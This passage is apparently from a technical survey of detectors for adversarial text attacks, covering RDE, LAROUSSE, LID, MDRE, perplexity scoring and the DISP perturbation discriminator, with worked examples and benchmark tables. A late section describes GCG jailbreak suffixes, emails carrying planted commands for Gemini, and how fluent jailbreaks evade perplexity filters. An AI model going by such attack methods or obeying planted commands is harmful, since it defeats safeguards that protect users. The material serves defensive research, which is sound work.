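Two identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ determines how fast it falls. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 8,000 training texts and compute their feature vectors z_1, …, z_8000.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair, which gives a table of 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns.
3. Centre the table: subtract the row average and the column average from each entry, then add the overall average.
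4. Find the eigenvectors of the centred table with the 100 largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector v_j contains one weight for each training text.
5. For a new text z, compute its similarity to all 8,000 training texts, centre these values in the same way (written k̃), and form 100 weighted sums:

y_j = (1/√λ_j) × sum over i of v_ij k̃(z_i, z),

where λ_j is the eigenvalue of v_j. These 100 numbers replace the original 768. The result is the same as running ordinary PCA in a much larger space of non-linear features, but the program never has to construct that space.

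A small example shows what the curved patterns add. Take the earlier class with two groups of reviews, at −3 and 3 on one feature, and put an altered text at 0. Any linear rescaling of that feature still puts the altered text halfway between the groups. Now replace the feature with two similarities, one to a review at −3 and one to a review at 3, with γ = 0.25:

| Position | Similarity to −3 | Similarity to 3 | Sum |
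|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum separates the altered text from both groups. Kernel PCA uses weighted sums of this kind but keeps only those that vary most among the training texts, which may not be the ones that reveal an attack.

Yoo and colleagues did not use the full training sets because the table of similarities takes so much memory. With 8,000 texts, it has 64 million entries, or about half a gigabyte in standard double precision. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, with 1.28 million training images. Memory grows with the square of the number of examples and computing time with the cube, so they approximated the kernel, using either random features or similarities to a small set of landmark images.

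Fang and colleagues measure the reconstruction error, the part of an image's representation that falls outside the retained components, while RDE measures how probable a text is within those components. A text far from all 8,000 training texts has a similarity near zero to each of them, so all such texts get almost the same 100 coordinates, and this shared point may not lie far from the class means. The reconstruction error would be large for such a text because the retained components capture so little of it.

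### The Minimum Covariance Determinant

Compression does not remove unusual training texts. These texts inflate the estimated covariance, which makes them look ordinary, an effect statisticians call masking. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017) demonstrate masking in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* on 59 Italian wines with 13 chemical measurements each. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance flagged none of the wines as outliers, while a robust version clearly flagged seven.

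The robust version uses the Minimum Covariance Determinant (MCD), a 1984 method. MCD selects the h of n points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and estimates the mean and covariance from those points alone. The determinant measures the volume of a cloud of points, so MCD selects the most compact subset.

With a single feature, the determinant is the variance. Suppose five training reviews have the values 1, 3, 4, 5 and 20, and h is 3. The three values with the smallest variance are 3, 4 and 5, with mean 4 and variance 0.67. That variance underestimates the spread of the whole class, because the method chose points that are close together. Hubert and colleagues give a correction factor that makes the estimate right for Gaussian data. Here the factor is about 4.7, and multiplying by it raises the variance to 3.1.

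A reweighting step then readmits points that the first selection left out unnecessarily. It keeps every point whose squared distance is below 5.02, the 97.5th percentile for Gaussian data with one feature. The review at 1 has a squared distance of 2.9 and is readmitted, while the review at 20 has a squared distance of 82 and stays out. The four reviews kept have mean 3.25 and variance 2.19.

Suppose an altered text falls at 12. The ordinary fit to all five reviews has mean 6.6 and variance 46.6, so the text's squared distance is only 0.6. Under the robust fit, it is 35.

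An exact search would have to try every subset of size h, which is impossible for thousands of texts. The usual algorithm, FastMCD, starts from small random subsets and improves them in "concentration steps". Each step computes the mean and covariance of the current subset, measures the distance of every point, and takes the h nearest as the new subset. The determinant never increases from one step to the next. In the example, a bad start with 4, 5 and 20 has mean 9.67 and variance 53.6. The three values nearest to 9.67 are 3, 4 and 5, so a single step finds the best subset. FastMCD takes two steps from each of many starts, continues with the ten best results, and keeps the one with the smallest determinant, which is not guaranteed to be the true minimum.

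Yoo and colleagues used the default size,

h = (N + P + 1) / 2,

where N is the number of training texts in the class and P the number of retained dimensions. With 4,000 texts and 100 dimensions, h is 2,050, or just over half. This is the most robust choice, since almost half the data could be arbitrary without ruining the estimate. The price is precision. For ten Gaussian features, Hubert and colleagues report that the variances from a half-size subset are only 20.5% as efficient as ordinary estimates, so they need about five times as much data for the same accuracy. Reweighting raises the efficiency to 82%. The implementation in scikit-learn's *MinCovDet*, part of the software library that Yoo and colleagues used, includes the reweighting step.

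### The full algorithm

To fit the detector, the defender does the following:

1. Run 8,000 training texts through the victim classifier and collect their feature vectors from the last attention layer.
2. Fit kernel PCA to all the vectors together and reduce each one to 100 numbers.
3. Separate the compressed vectors by their true class. For each class k, use MCD to estimate a mean μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ_k.

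For each incoming text, the detector then takes these steps:

4. Run the text through the victim classifier to get its feature vector and its predicted label ŷ.
5. Reduce the feature vector to 100 numbers with the kernel PCA from step 2.
6. Compute the Gaussian density of the result under μ_ŷ and Σ_ŷ, and flag the text if the density is below the detection threshold.

In the five-review example, the robust fit gives the altered text at 12 a log density of −18.8, compared with −1.4 for an ordinary review at 4. The ordinary fit gives −3.2 and −2.9, so almost any useful threshold would let the altered text through.

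Estimating the parameters takes about 25 seconds. As in the baseline, the fit uses true labels but scoring uses the predicted label.

### What each repair adds

Yoo and colleagues measured the gains separately on IMDB film reviews. The table gives results for BERT. Each cell shows the AUC on the left and the TPR at a 10% FPR on the right, both in percent.

| Attack | MLE | Ordinary PCA | Kernel PCA | Kernel PCA and MCD (full RDE) |
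|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.5 / 86.3 | 95.2 / 89.5 | 96.8 / 96.3 | 97.7 / 96.6 |
| PWWS | 92.4 / 75.7 | 93.1 / 77.9 | 94.6 / 86.9 | 95.2 / 87.8 |
| BAE | 93.7 / 81.8 | 94.2 / 83.5 | 95.8 / 92.5 | 96.9 / 93.8 |
| TextFooler-adjusted | 95.3 / 88.3 | 96.2 / 92.8 | 97.6 / 98.2 | 98.7 / 98.8 |

For BERT on this dataset, ordinary PCA already removes the thinnest directions, but it raises the AUC by less than a point. The radial kernel adds about 1.5 points, and MCD adds 0.6 to 1.1. Fixing the ill-conditioned covariance, which motivated the method, therefore accounts for only a modest part of the improvement. For RoBERTa, ordinary PCA adds 1.4 to 2.3 points, and the radial kernel adds another 1.3 to 2.0.

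The gains in TPR are larger and matter more to an operator with a fixed threshold. Against PWWS on BERT, the baseline misses about 24 of every 100 attacks, while full RDE misses about 12.

Discarding 668 of BERT's 768 dimensions did not hurt detection, even though Kamoi and Kobayashi found that low-variance directions revealed unfamiliar images better than the main directions did. But the 100 dimensions that remain probably still include many that the classifier barely uses, because a two-class decision depends on a single direction in feature space.

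MCD is less consistent on AG News, a dataset of news items in four topics. With RoBERTa, adding it to kernel PCA lowered the AUC from 96.1% to 95.7% against TextFooler and from 94.8% to 93.9% against PWWS. With BERT, both AUCs fell by 0.2 points, little more than the variation between repeated runs. But MCD helped a great deal against the other two attacks. With RoBERTa, it raised the TPR from 77.8% to 89.3% against BAE and from 82.6% to 94.4% against TextFooler-adjusted. The declines may be partly due to a shortage of data, because four classes leave fewer texts for each estimate, around 2,000 if the sample splits evenly, and MCD initially uses only about half of them. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the gains came on the same dataset.

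The largest improvement over the baseline came on Yelp restaurant reviews, and only for BERT. The figures are AUC in percent.

| Attack | BERT, MLE | BERT, RDE | RoBERTa, MLE | RoBERTa, RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 66.5 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| PWWS | 66.9 | 94.9 | 94.5 | 95.3 |
| BAE | 67.5 | 96.2 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| TextFooler-adjusted | 66.7 | 96.4 | 95.0 | 96.5 |

The baseline's AUC for BERT is almost the same against all four attacks, though they differ widely in subtlety. This suggests that the problem is its model of clean texts. A mismatch between the two classes would produce this pattern. If the faulty fit made every text labelled "positive" look more suspicious than any text labelled "negative", the threshold at a 10% FPR would fall among the positive texts, and the detector would miss every attack that ends in the negative class. Its TPR could not exceed about 50%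 if the attacks were evenly divided between the classes, and the measured values are between 38% and 42%. The published figures fit this explanation but do not prove it. They also do not show whether kernel PCA or MCD produced the improvement, because Yoo and colleagues did not report the two steps separately for Yelp.

RDE also improved on the baseline against an attack that misspells words. In three of four tests, it raised AUC by only 0.8 to 3.3 points. In the fourth, with RoBERTa on AG News, it raised AUC from 77.5% to 91.0%.

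### Choosing the settings

Yoo and colleagues kept P at 100 and h at its default in all their main experiments. They then varied one setting at a time for TextFooler attacks on BERT with IMDB reviews, and RDE outperformed the versions that leave out a step over a wide range of values. The test covers only this combination, where MCD adds less than a point of AUC, so it gives little evidence about datasets where the robust step matters more. It also leaves out γ, which controls how local the similarities are.

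The default subset size of about half the data can be wasteful when a class has few outliers. Li and Jin (2026), in *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, show that the initial subset size h still matters after reweighting, because it changes the distances that decide which points return. They used six measurements of each of 100 genuine and 100 counterfeit Swiss banknotes. For the counterfeits, reweighting kept 79 notes when h was 53 and 82 when h was 75.

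Their alternative increases h step by step and tracks the distance to the nearest excluded point. This distance can rise as the subset takes in the last regular points while a separate group remains outside. Once members of that group enter, they shift the mean and widen the covariance, so the distance falls. Li and Jin therefore stop increasing h at the first sustained peak in this distance. The rule chose 85 of the counterfeit notes and 99 of the genuine ones, although the two samples were the same size. They tested the rule on simulated and ordinary statistical data, not text features, but a defender could apply it to each class in RDE without adversarial examples.

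The number of dimensions also determines how many texts the fit needs. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five observations per dimension, which means more than 500 texts for 100 dimensions. Older documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.covariance.EllipticEnvelope*, an outlier detector built on MCD, recommends more observations than the square of the number of dimensions, which would be more than 10,000 texts. RDE has about 4,000 texts per class in a balanced two-class task, enough for the first standard but not the second.

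### Where RDE should fail

In the measured results, RDE is most clearly weak on short texts. On SST-2, which contains film-review sentences with a median length of 16 words, it caught between 48% and 74% of attacks at a 10% FPR. On IMDB, where the median is 161 words, it caught between 88% and 99%. Yoo and colleagues suggest that length may be the cause. A short sentence has few informative words, so even a clean one can leave the classifier uncertain, with features close to the decision boundary. If many clean texts lie there, the threshold has to let them pass, and altered texts in the same region pass too. Length cannot be the only factor, because AG News items have a median of 44 words and the AUC there is still at least 93.9%.

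MCD helps most on SST-2. With RoBERTa, it raised the TPR against PWWS from 53.1% to 67.7%. This fits Yoo and colleagues' plot of BERT's features for the same dataset, in which outliers had visibly pulled the ordinary means towards them.

A class made up of several groups is a harder problem, because RDE still fits one Gaussian to each class. According to scikit-learn's documentation, MCD is likely to fail on data with more than one peak. Suppose a class has 4,000 negative reviews, 2,400 about acting and 1,600 about sound, and the two groups lie far apart. MCD needs only 2,050 texts, so it can fit the acting reviews alone and treat every complaint about sound as an outlier. If there are equally many positive reviews, the complaints about sound make up 20% of all clean texts, so a threshold that allows 10% false alarms would flag half of them and miss an altered text that lies nearer to the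 acting reviews. The ordinary fit would cover both groups, but it would also accept texts in the gap between them. Kernel PCA may not help here, since a radial kernel tends to keep distant groups apart.

The same limitation applies more strongly when there are no classes. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts RDE to text generation, where the score indicates how uncertain a model's output is. It fits one Gaussian to the whole training set, so that Gaussian has to cover every subject in the set.

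RDE uses the victim classifier's hidden representations, so Zhu and colleagues class it as a white-box method. A customer who gets only labels and confidence scores from a commercial service cannot use it. The defender also needs thousands of labelled training texts and has to store their feature vectors, because kernel PCA compares every incoming text with all 8,000 stored vectors. If the company retrains the classifier, the feature space changes and the defender has to refit the detector.

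## Density without a Gaussian: data depth, local dimension and perplexity

RDE still describes each class with a single Gaussian. A detector can also judge how typical a text is without a covariance matrix, by counting the training texts around it, by comparing how far away its nearest neighbours are, or by using a language model to compute how probable its wording is.

### Halfspace-mass depth

A depth function gives a point a score between 0 and 1, which is high near the centre of a dataset and low at its edges. Halfspace-mass depth uses random flat cuts through the feature space:

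depth(z) = average over random cuts of the share of the class that lies on the same side as z.

Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, built a detector called LAROUSSE on this score. Like RDE, it takes the victim classifier's feature vector, compares it with training texts of the predicted class, and needs no adversarial examples. To prepare it, the defender repeats these steps 10,000 times for each class:

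1. Draw 32 training texts of the class at random.
2. Pick a random direction in the feature space and project the 32 feature vectors onto it, which leaves one number per text.
3. Place a cut at a random point in the middle half of the range of these numbers.
4. Record the share of the 32 texts on each side of the cut.

For a new text, the program finds which side of each cut the text falls on and averages the 10,000 recorded shares. A low average is a sign that the text may be adversarial.

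The five reviews from the previous section, at 1, 3, 4, 5 and 20 on a single feature, show how this works. Their range is 1 to 20, so the cuts fall between 5.75 and 15.25. Every cut puts the reviews at 1, 3, 4 and 5 (80%) on the left and the one at 20 (20%) on the right, so the first four have a depth of 0.8. About 66% of the cuts fall to the left of the altered text at 12 and put it on the same side as the review at 20, so its depth is 0.66 × 0.2 + 0.34 × 0.8, or about 0.4.

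The outlier at 20 hid the altered text in the ordinary Gaussian fit, but it doesn't here. An outlier at 200 would still hide it, because every cut would fall between 50 and 151, leaving the altered text on the same side as most other texts. The small samples limit this effect; if one text in 4,000 is that extreme, fewer than 1% of the samples include it.

The score never divides by a variance, so a tiny error in a direction where the class barely varies cannot add a million to it. But this also makes the method less sensitive to such directions. In the first example of Mahalanobis distance, with variances of 4 and 0.04, (0, 1) was much further from the mean than (3, 0). Halfspace-mass depth reverses this order. Along a random direction, (3, 0) lies more than one standard deviation from the centre 94% of the time, and (0, 1) only 29% of the time. If the effects of word swaps show up in low-variance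 directions, as Kamoi and Kobayashi found for unfamiliar images, random cuts will mostly miss them.

A class with two separate groups is still a problem. Suppose half the negative reviews lie at −3 and half at 3. Any cut through 0 leaves half the class on each side, so an altered text at 0 gets a depth of 0.5, the same as the genuine reviews. The method works well only if the class has a single centre, even though it does not assume a bell curve.

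### How much LAROUSSE gains

Colombo and colleagues tested LAROUSSE on nine attacks, three datasets (IMDB, AG News and SST-2) and two classifiers, which makes 54 combinations, although one attack failed on IMDB. They added five attacks to the four in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. Three misspell words, and two search for word substitutions in other ways.

The table gives averages in percent. The FPR here is the share of clean texts flagged when the threshold is set to catch 90% of attacks, so lower is better. "Logits" are the final layer's class scores, two for a sentiment classifier and four for AG News.

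| Detector | BERT, AUC | BERT, FPR | RoBERTa, AUC | RoBERTa, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis on features | 88.8 | 49.7 | 89.9 | 44.1 |
| Mahalanobis on logits | 90.1 | 32.3 | 90.0 | 31.9 |
| LAROUSSE on features | 92.0 | 32.1 | 93.4 | 29.0 |
| LAROUSSE on logits | 91.9 | 35.8 | 92.8 | 32.1 |

On the same feature vectors, LAROUSSE's AUC is 3.2 points higher than the Mahalanobis detector's for BERT and 3.5 points higher for RoBERTa, and its false positive rate is about 15 to 18 points lower. Much of the difference in false positive rate disappears if the Mahalanobis detector uses logits instead, and for BERT the two rates are then almost identical.

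The gain also depends on the dataset. On SST-2, LAROUSSE reached an AUC of 88.7%, compared with 82.4% for Mahalanobis distance on the same features. On IMDB, it reached 96.6%, compared with 93.6%. But on AG News, the Mahalanobis detector on logits did best, with an AUC of 94.8% and an FPR of 23.9%, compared with 92.8% and 39.8% for LAROUSSE. These comparisons use the plain Mahalanobis detector, not RDE, so they don't show whether depth is better than a Gaussian with RDE's corrections.

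Small differences in FPR mean little. Colombo and colleagues repeated each test with ten different selections of texts, and for two of the attacks on IMDB, the choice of texts alone changed the FPR by more than 30 points.

They also measured how much clean and adversarial texts differ at each layer of the classifier. The last layers separated them best, but the best single layer varied with the dataset. This suggests that a detector could benefit from using several layers.

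### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If the data lie along a line, doubling the radius of a search doubles the number of neighbours. On a plane it multiplies the number by four, and in three dimensions by eight. Let F(r) be the share of the data within distance r of the point, and F′(r) its rate of growth. Then

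LID(r) = r F′(r) / F(r).

If F(r) is proportional to rᵐ, this formula gives m, the number of dimensions. In practice a program estimates it from the distances r_1, …, r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID = −1 / (average over i of log(r_i / r_k)).

Suppose a clean text has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average log ratio is −0.59, so the estimate is 1.7. Suppose an altered text in an empty region has its four nearest neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4. The average is then −0.12 and the estimate is 8.5. The altered text gets a higher value because its neighbours are all far away and at about the same distance.

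The estimate depends only on the ratios between neighbour distances, so neighbours at distances 10, 20, 30 and 40 also give 1.7, although this text is ten times further from the training data than the clean one. A single LID value can therefore miss a text that lies far from the training data if its neighbour distances are in the same proportions as a clean text's.

Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022) adapted LID from images to text in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*. They take the hidden state of the first token at each of BERT-base's 12 layers and compute one LID estimate per layer. They then train a logistic regression on these 12 numbers to separate adversarial from clean texts.

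The regression has to be trained on labelled adversarial and original texts, so a defender who has never seen the attack cannot build this detector. For each attack, Liu and colleagues trained on 80% of the adversarial texts and their originals and tested on the other 20%. For word substitutions on IMDB, that means about 15,400 training texts, roughly half of them adversarial.

### Distances in several models

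Liu and colleagues also proposed the MultiDistance Representation Ensemble Method (MDRE), which measures the distance to a single neighbour in several models. For each model j, it computes

d_j(x) = the smallest distance ‖v_j(x) − v_j(t)‖ over training texts t with the same predicted label as x,

where v_j(x) is model j's vector for the text x. The four models are BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART, all pretrained language models of similar size. A logistic regression learns from the four distances, again using adversarial examples.

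In the invented review classifier, the original positive review lies at (3.8, 1.2). If the nearest positive training review is at (3.9, 1.3), the distance between them is 0.14. The classifier labels the altered version, at (2.4, 2.5), "negative". If the nearest negative training review is at (1.6, 3.3), the distance is 1.13.

MDRE works well when a class contains two groups. If genuine reviews cluster around −3 and 3, an altered text at 0 is about 3 units from its nearest neighbour, while a typical genuine review has one close by. But because the distance depends on a single neighbour, one odd training review next to the altered text would make that text look normal.

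Using several models could also help because an attack aimed at one classifier often fails to fool others. For example, RoBERTa correctly labelled 87% of the IMDB texts whose word substitutions had fooled BERT. A model that isn't fooled may place the altered text near its true class, far from training texts with the false label.

Liu and colleagues tested both detectors on IMDB and on MultiNLI, where a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The test sets contain equal numbers of adversarial and clean texts, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The attacks misspell words, substitute words chosen by a genetic search, or rephrase the text by translating it into another language and back.

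| Dataset and attack | LID accuracy | MDRE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, misspellings | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| IMDB, word substitutions | 84.1% | 75.6% |
| IMDB, translation | 90.9% | 95.1% |
| MultiNLI, misspellings | 73.3% | 70.2% |
| MultiNLI, word substitutions | 58.5% | 63.2% |
| MultiNLI, translation | 61.5% | 68.1% |

The misspelling attack could make up to 256 changes to an IMDB review, so the high accuracy there is unsurprising. One of its outputs begins "TZyTis is a sotry of two misifts". Word substitutions are harder for both detectors to catch. On IMDB, MDRE did worse against them than FGWS, a frequency-based detector that reached 79.6%.

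The extra models barely improved detection of word substitutions on IMDB, where BERT's distance alone gave 75.4% accuracy and all four models together gave 75.6%. They helped more against translation attacks, raising accuracy from 91.3% to 95.1%. So models that the attack fails to fool add less to the detection of word substitutions than you might expect from their accuracy on the altered texts.

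Results on MultiNLI are much weaker. Its texts average 34 words, compared with 262 for IMDB, and the test sentences come from different kinds of sources from the training sentences. Clean test texts may therefore lie far from the training data. In one MultiNLI example, MDRE detected an attack that LID missed, which changed only "declined" to "dipped" in "Profits declined because less sales were missed".

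All these figures are for regressions trained and tested on the same attack. LID did worse on unfamiliar attacks in Lee and colleagues' image tests, and the same could well happen with text.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. A model such as GPT-2 reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of the whole text is the product of these values:

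p(x) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × … × p(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1}).

This product shrinks with every token, so a long text always looks less probable than a short one. To remove most of the effect of length, take the logarithm, average over the T tokens and reverse the sign. Perplexity is the exponential of the result:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/T) × sum over t of log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})) = p(x)^(−1/T).

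A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The formula can also condition each probability on text that comes before the passage being scored. For example, *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) scores each entry in a computer system's log given the previous entries and flags those with high perplexity as possible attacks.

Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 1,000^(1/4), or 5.6. If an attack replaces the last token with one of probability 0.0001, the product falls to 0.000001 and the perplexity rises to 31.6.

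Averaging is essential because a text's total probability shrinks as the text gets longer. A text of 100 tokens with probability 0.1 each has a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and one of 200 such tokens has 10⁻²⁰⁰, but both have a perplexity of 10. Liu and colleagues used the product of the probabilities, without averaging, as a baseline. It detected attacks no better than guessing, and they noted that the scores depended heavily on the number of words.

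But averaging also dilutes the effect of an odd word. If a replacement changes one token's probability from p_old to p_new and leaves the other probabilities alone, the perplexity is multiplied by

(p_old / p_new)^(1/T).

The table shows the resulting increase for one replacement.

| Length in tokens | New word 1,000 times less likely | New word half as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 462% | 19% |
| 16 | 54% | 4.4% |
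| 160 | 4.4% | 0.4% |

In a 160-token review, replacing one token with a word 1,000 times less likely raises perplexity by only 4.4%, and genuine reviews differ from one another by far more than that. An attack that changes many words is easier to detect. Replacing a tenth of the tokens with words 1,000 times less likely roughly doubles the perplexity, whatever the length of the text.

A fluent replacement is hard to detect from perplexity, even in a short text. BAE's replacement may be nearly as probable as the original word, or more probable if the original was unusual. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates how little perplexity has to do with meaning. GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237, and "This film is goodd" 1,045. The misspelling raises perplexity far more than the swap that reverses the meaning.

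### Density over features and density over words

LAROUSSE, LID and MDRE all measure whether a model's representation of the text is unusual, based on density over feature vectors. Perplexity measures density over words, and a language model can compute it without information about the victim classifier.

Because of this difference, feature-based and perplexity detectors can miss different attacks. A text full of rare words can still have a feature vector in the middle of the wrong class, so a feature-based detector misses it. A fluent word swap can push the feature vector into an empty region near the decision boundary while every word remains probable, so a perplexity detector misses it. When Yoo and colleagues made attacks continue past the decision boundary, the feature-based scores got worse at detecting them and perplexity got better.

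Colombo and colleagues included a GPT-2 score in their tests, and the results show the same contrast. They summed the score over all tokens instead of averaging it, so length also affected it. The figures below are the average FPR for BERT when each detector catches 90% of attacks.

| Attack | GPT-2 score | LAROUSSE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 38.8% | 48.8% |
| TextFooler-adjusted (close synonyms) | 70.3% | 7.9% |

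Neither score would be usable against DeepWordBug at these rates. But Colombo and colleagues suggest that combining scores could work better than using either alone, because the two fail on different texts.

Perplexity can also flag honest text that the classifier handles easily, such as a review in dialect.

### Perplexity as a filter on prompts

Perplexity gained a second use in 2023, after researchers published GCG, an automatic jailbreak. GCG appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts them until a large language model stops refusing. The string is usually gibberish, which a perplexity filter should detect easily.

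Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested such a filter on five open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among harmful requests without the added string, so the filter flags gibberish rather than harmful content. At most 1% of the attacked prompts passed.

This works because GCG's string has 20 tokens and the request is often no longer than that, so little ordinary text dilutes the string's effect on perplexity. A long document would dilute it more. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed version, which computes perplexity over chunks of 10 tokens and flags the prompt if any chunk exceeds the threshold. In a chunk of 10, making one token 1,000 times less likely doubles the perplexity. But a long benign prompt contains more chunks, and so more chances of a false alarm.

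On average, the plain filter flagged 6% of the prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of general user requests, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting so many honest users untenable, but thought the filter could help select prompts for a second check.

The same approach works on instructions hidden in documents. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a filter on emails in which an attacker had planted commands for Google's Gemini assistant. It caught between about two-thirds and nine-tenths of the unreadable commands, depending on the setting, and flagged at most 1% of ordinary emails. A window of 20 tokens worked best. The filter did poorly against commands in ordinary English. It requires little extra computation, since a language model computes the token probabilities anyway.

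Most jailbreaks do not need gibberish, and a perplexity filter can be useless against fluent ones. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity detector on about 3,000 records of fluent attacks, and it flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. The study blames the detector's deployment rather than its design, because the method was built for unreadable prompts and its inventors had already warned that it misses prompts written by people. BAE exploits the same weakness in classifiers, but the problem is worse with jailbreaks because their writers can choose any wording, whereas a synonym attack has to stay close to an existing text.

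Perplexity filters also raise false alarms. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), one such filter wrongly rejected about one benign prompt in eight, compared with about one in fifty for two safeguards that use language models to judge the content.

It is harder to predict which harmless prompts the filter will flag. Shi and colleagues expected code, web addresses and mathematics to raise false alarms because they naturally have high perplexity. But *SelfGrader* (2026) reports none on its sets of mathematics and programming problems, and all the filter's false alarms came from AlpacaEval. The results may depend on the language model and the threshold. Very short requests are another likely source of false alarms, since a single rare name can greatly raise the perplexity of a prompt of four or five tokens.

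## Perturbation discriminators: learning to spot altered words

Perplexity gives a whole text one score, so a single odd word can have little effect on it. A perturbation discriminator estimates separately for each word whether someone has altered it. *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known example, DISP, which has one component to find altered words and another to replace them. The victim classifier then labels the repaired text, so DISP works with any classifier without access to its internals.

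### How DISP learns what an alteration looks like

A discriminator needs training texts with the altered words marked. DISP creates them by altering ordinary texts in five ways and marking each word it changes. The table shows what each method does to the last word of "Old-form moviemaking at its best."

| Alteration | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | adds a character | beast |
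| Deletion | removes a character | bet |
| Swap | exchanges two neighbouring characters | bets |
| Random word | substitutes any word | aggrandize |
| Nearby word | substitutes one of the ten words with the nearest vectors | way |

The last example shows that a word with a nearby vector can be far from a synonym. DISP uses ordinary word vectors, without TextFooler's adjustment for synonyms.

BERT converts each token i into a vector T_i of 768 numbers that depends on the surrounding text. A logistic regression then computes two scores, one for "altered" and one for "original":

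score_c = w_c · T_i + b_c.

The higher score determines the label. Because T_i depends on context, the discriminator can accept "bets" in a sentence about horse racing and flag it in the film review.

### Restoring a word

DISP repairs each flagged word in three steps:

1. Take the flagged word with two tokens on either side, and mask the flagged word.
2. Run these five tokens through a second BERT model, and multiply its vector for the masked position by a learned matrix. The result is an estimated word vector of 300 numbers.
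3. Find the word whose vector lies nearest to the estimate, and put it in the text.

Zhou and colleagues train the second model on clean text by hiding one word at a time and minimising the squared distance between the model's estimate of that word's vector and the true vector. The last step is to search for the word whose vector is closest to the estimate. They speed up this search by linking nearby word vectors in a graph, which avoids comparing the estimate with every word in the vocabulary.

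The repair doesn't have to recover the original word for the classifier to label the text correctly. In a sentence calling a director "a very orignal artist", DISP replaced the misspelling with "imaginative", and the label remained positive. It did worse on "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", where it substituted "that" and the classifier labelled the review positive. Nothing else in the sentence indicates whether the reaction was good or bad. Minimizing squared error also makes repair harder. If "delight" and "disappointment" both fit, the best estimate is a point between their vectors, and the word nearest that point may be neither.

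### Results for individual words

For each test text, Zhou and colleagues generated 50 altered versions and kept one that changed the classifier's label. If none did, they kept the version on which the classifier was least confident. Many of the altered texts in their test set are therefore failed attacks. For example, BERT still correctly labelled 65% of the SST-2 sentences with an inserted character.

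They compared DISP with a spelling corrector, counting each word it changed as flagged. The table gives F1 for individual words, in percent.

| Alteration | SST-2, DISP | SST-2, spelling | IMDb, DISP | IMDb, spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 93 | 66 | 65 | 8 |
| Deletion | 89 | 59 | 61 | 7 |
| Swap | 91 | 65 | 64 | 8 |
| Random word | 73 | 17 | 45 | 2 |
| Nearby word | 51 | 15 | 20 | 1 |

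DISP does best on misspellings and worst on replacements with nearby words, which most resemble a word-substitution attack. The spelling corrector rarely catches real words in the wrong place. It finds 94% of insertions on both datasets, but on IMDb only 4% of the words it changes had been altered by the attack.

Long texts lower F1 because they contain more innocent words to flag by mistake. If each text has one altered word, as in the examples above, the number of innocent words flagged per text is

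recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

The spelling corrector wrongly flags about 0.9 unaltered words per SST-2 sentence and 21 per IMDb review. For DISP on nearby words, the figures are 0.6 and 0.8. IMDb reviews are about 14 times longer, so DISP wrongly flags about 3.3% of unaltered words on SST-2 and only 0.3% on IMDb. But it also finds a smaller share of the altered words on IMDb, 21% compared with 55% on SST-2.

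### Recovered accuracy

The next table shows the victim classifier's accuracy in percent, on clean texts and averaged over the five alterations.

| Defence | SST-2, clean | SST-2, altered | IMDb, clean | IMDb, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 63.5 | 94.3 | 85.7 |
| Spelling corrector | 91.7 | 78.2 | 91.9 | 87.8 |
| DISP | 92.3 | 80.8 | 93.8 | 93.1 |
| Both | 92.0 | 85.0 | 94.0 | 90.9 |

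To measure the effect of restoration errors, Zhou and colleagues replaced each flagged word with the true original. Accuracy on altered SST-2 texts rose from 80.8% to 84.3%, so these errors lower accuracy by about 3.5 points. Most of the remaining 8-point gap to clean accuracy probably comes from alterations that the discriminator missed.

The IMDb results for nearby words are harder to explain. DISP found only 21% of the altered words, and about four in five of the words it flagged were unaltered. Yet accuracy rose from 86.2% to 93.5%, close to the clean 94.3%. Perhaps the few swaps that changed a label were also the easiest to spot. Or the altered reviews may have been so close to the decision boundary that replacing an unaltered word also moved them back across it. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, provide some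 support for the second explanation, since one round of random changes, such as synonyms or inserted adverbs, undid more than half of the adversarial texts they tested.

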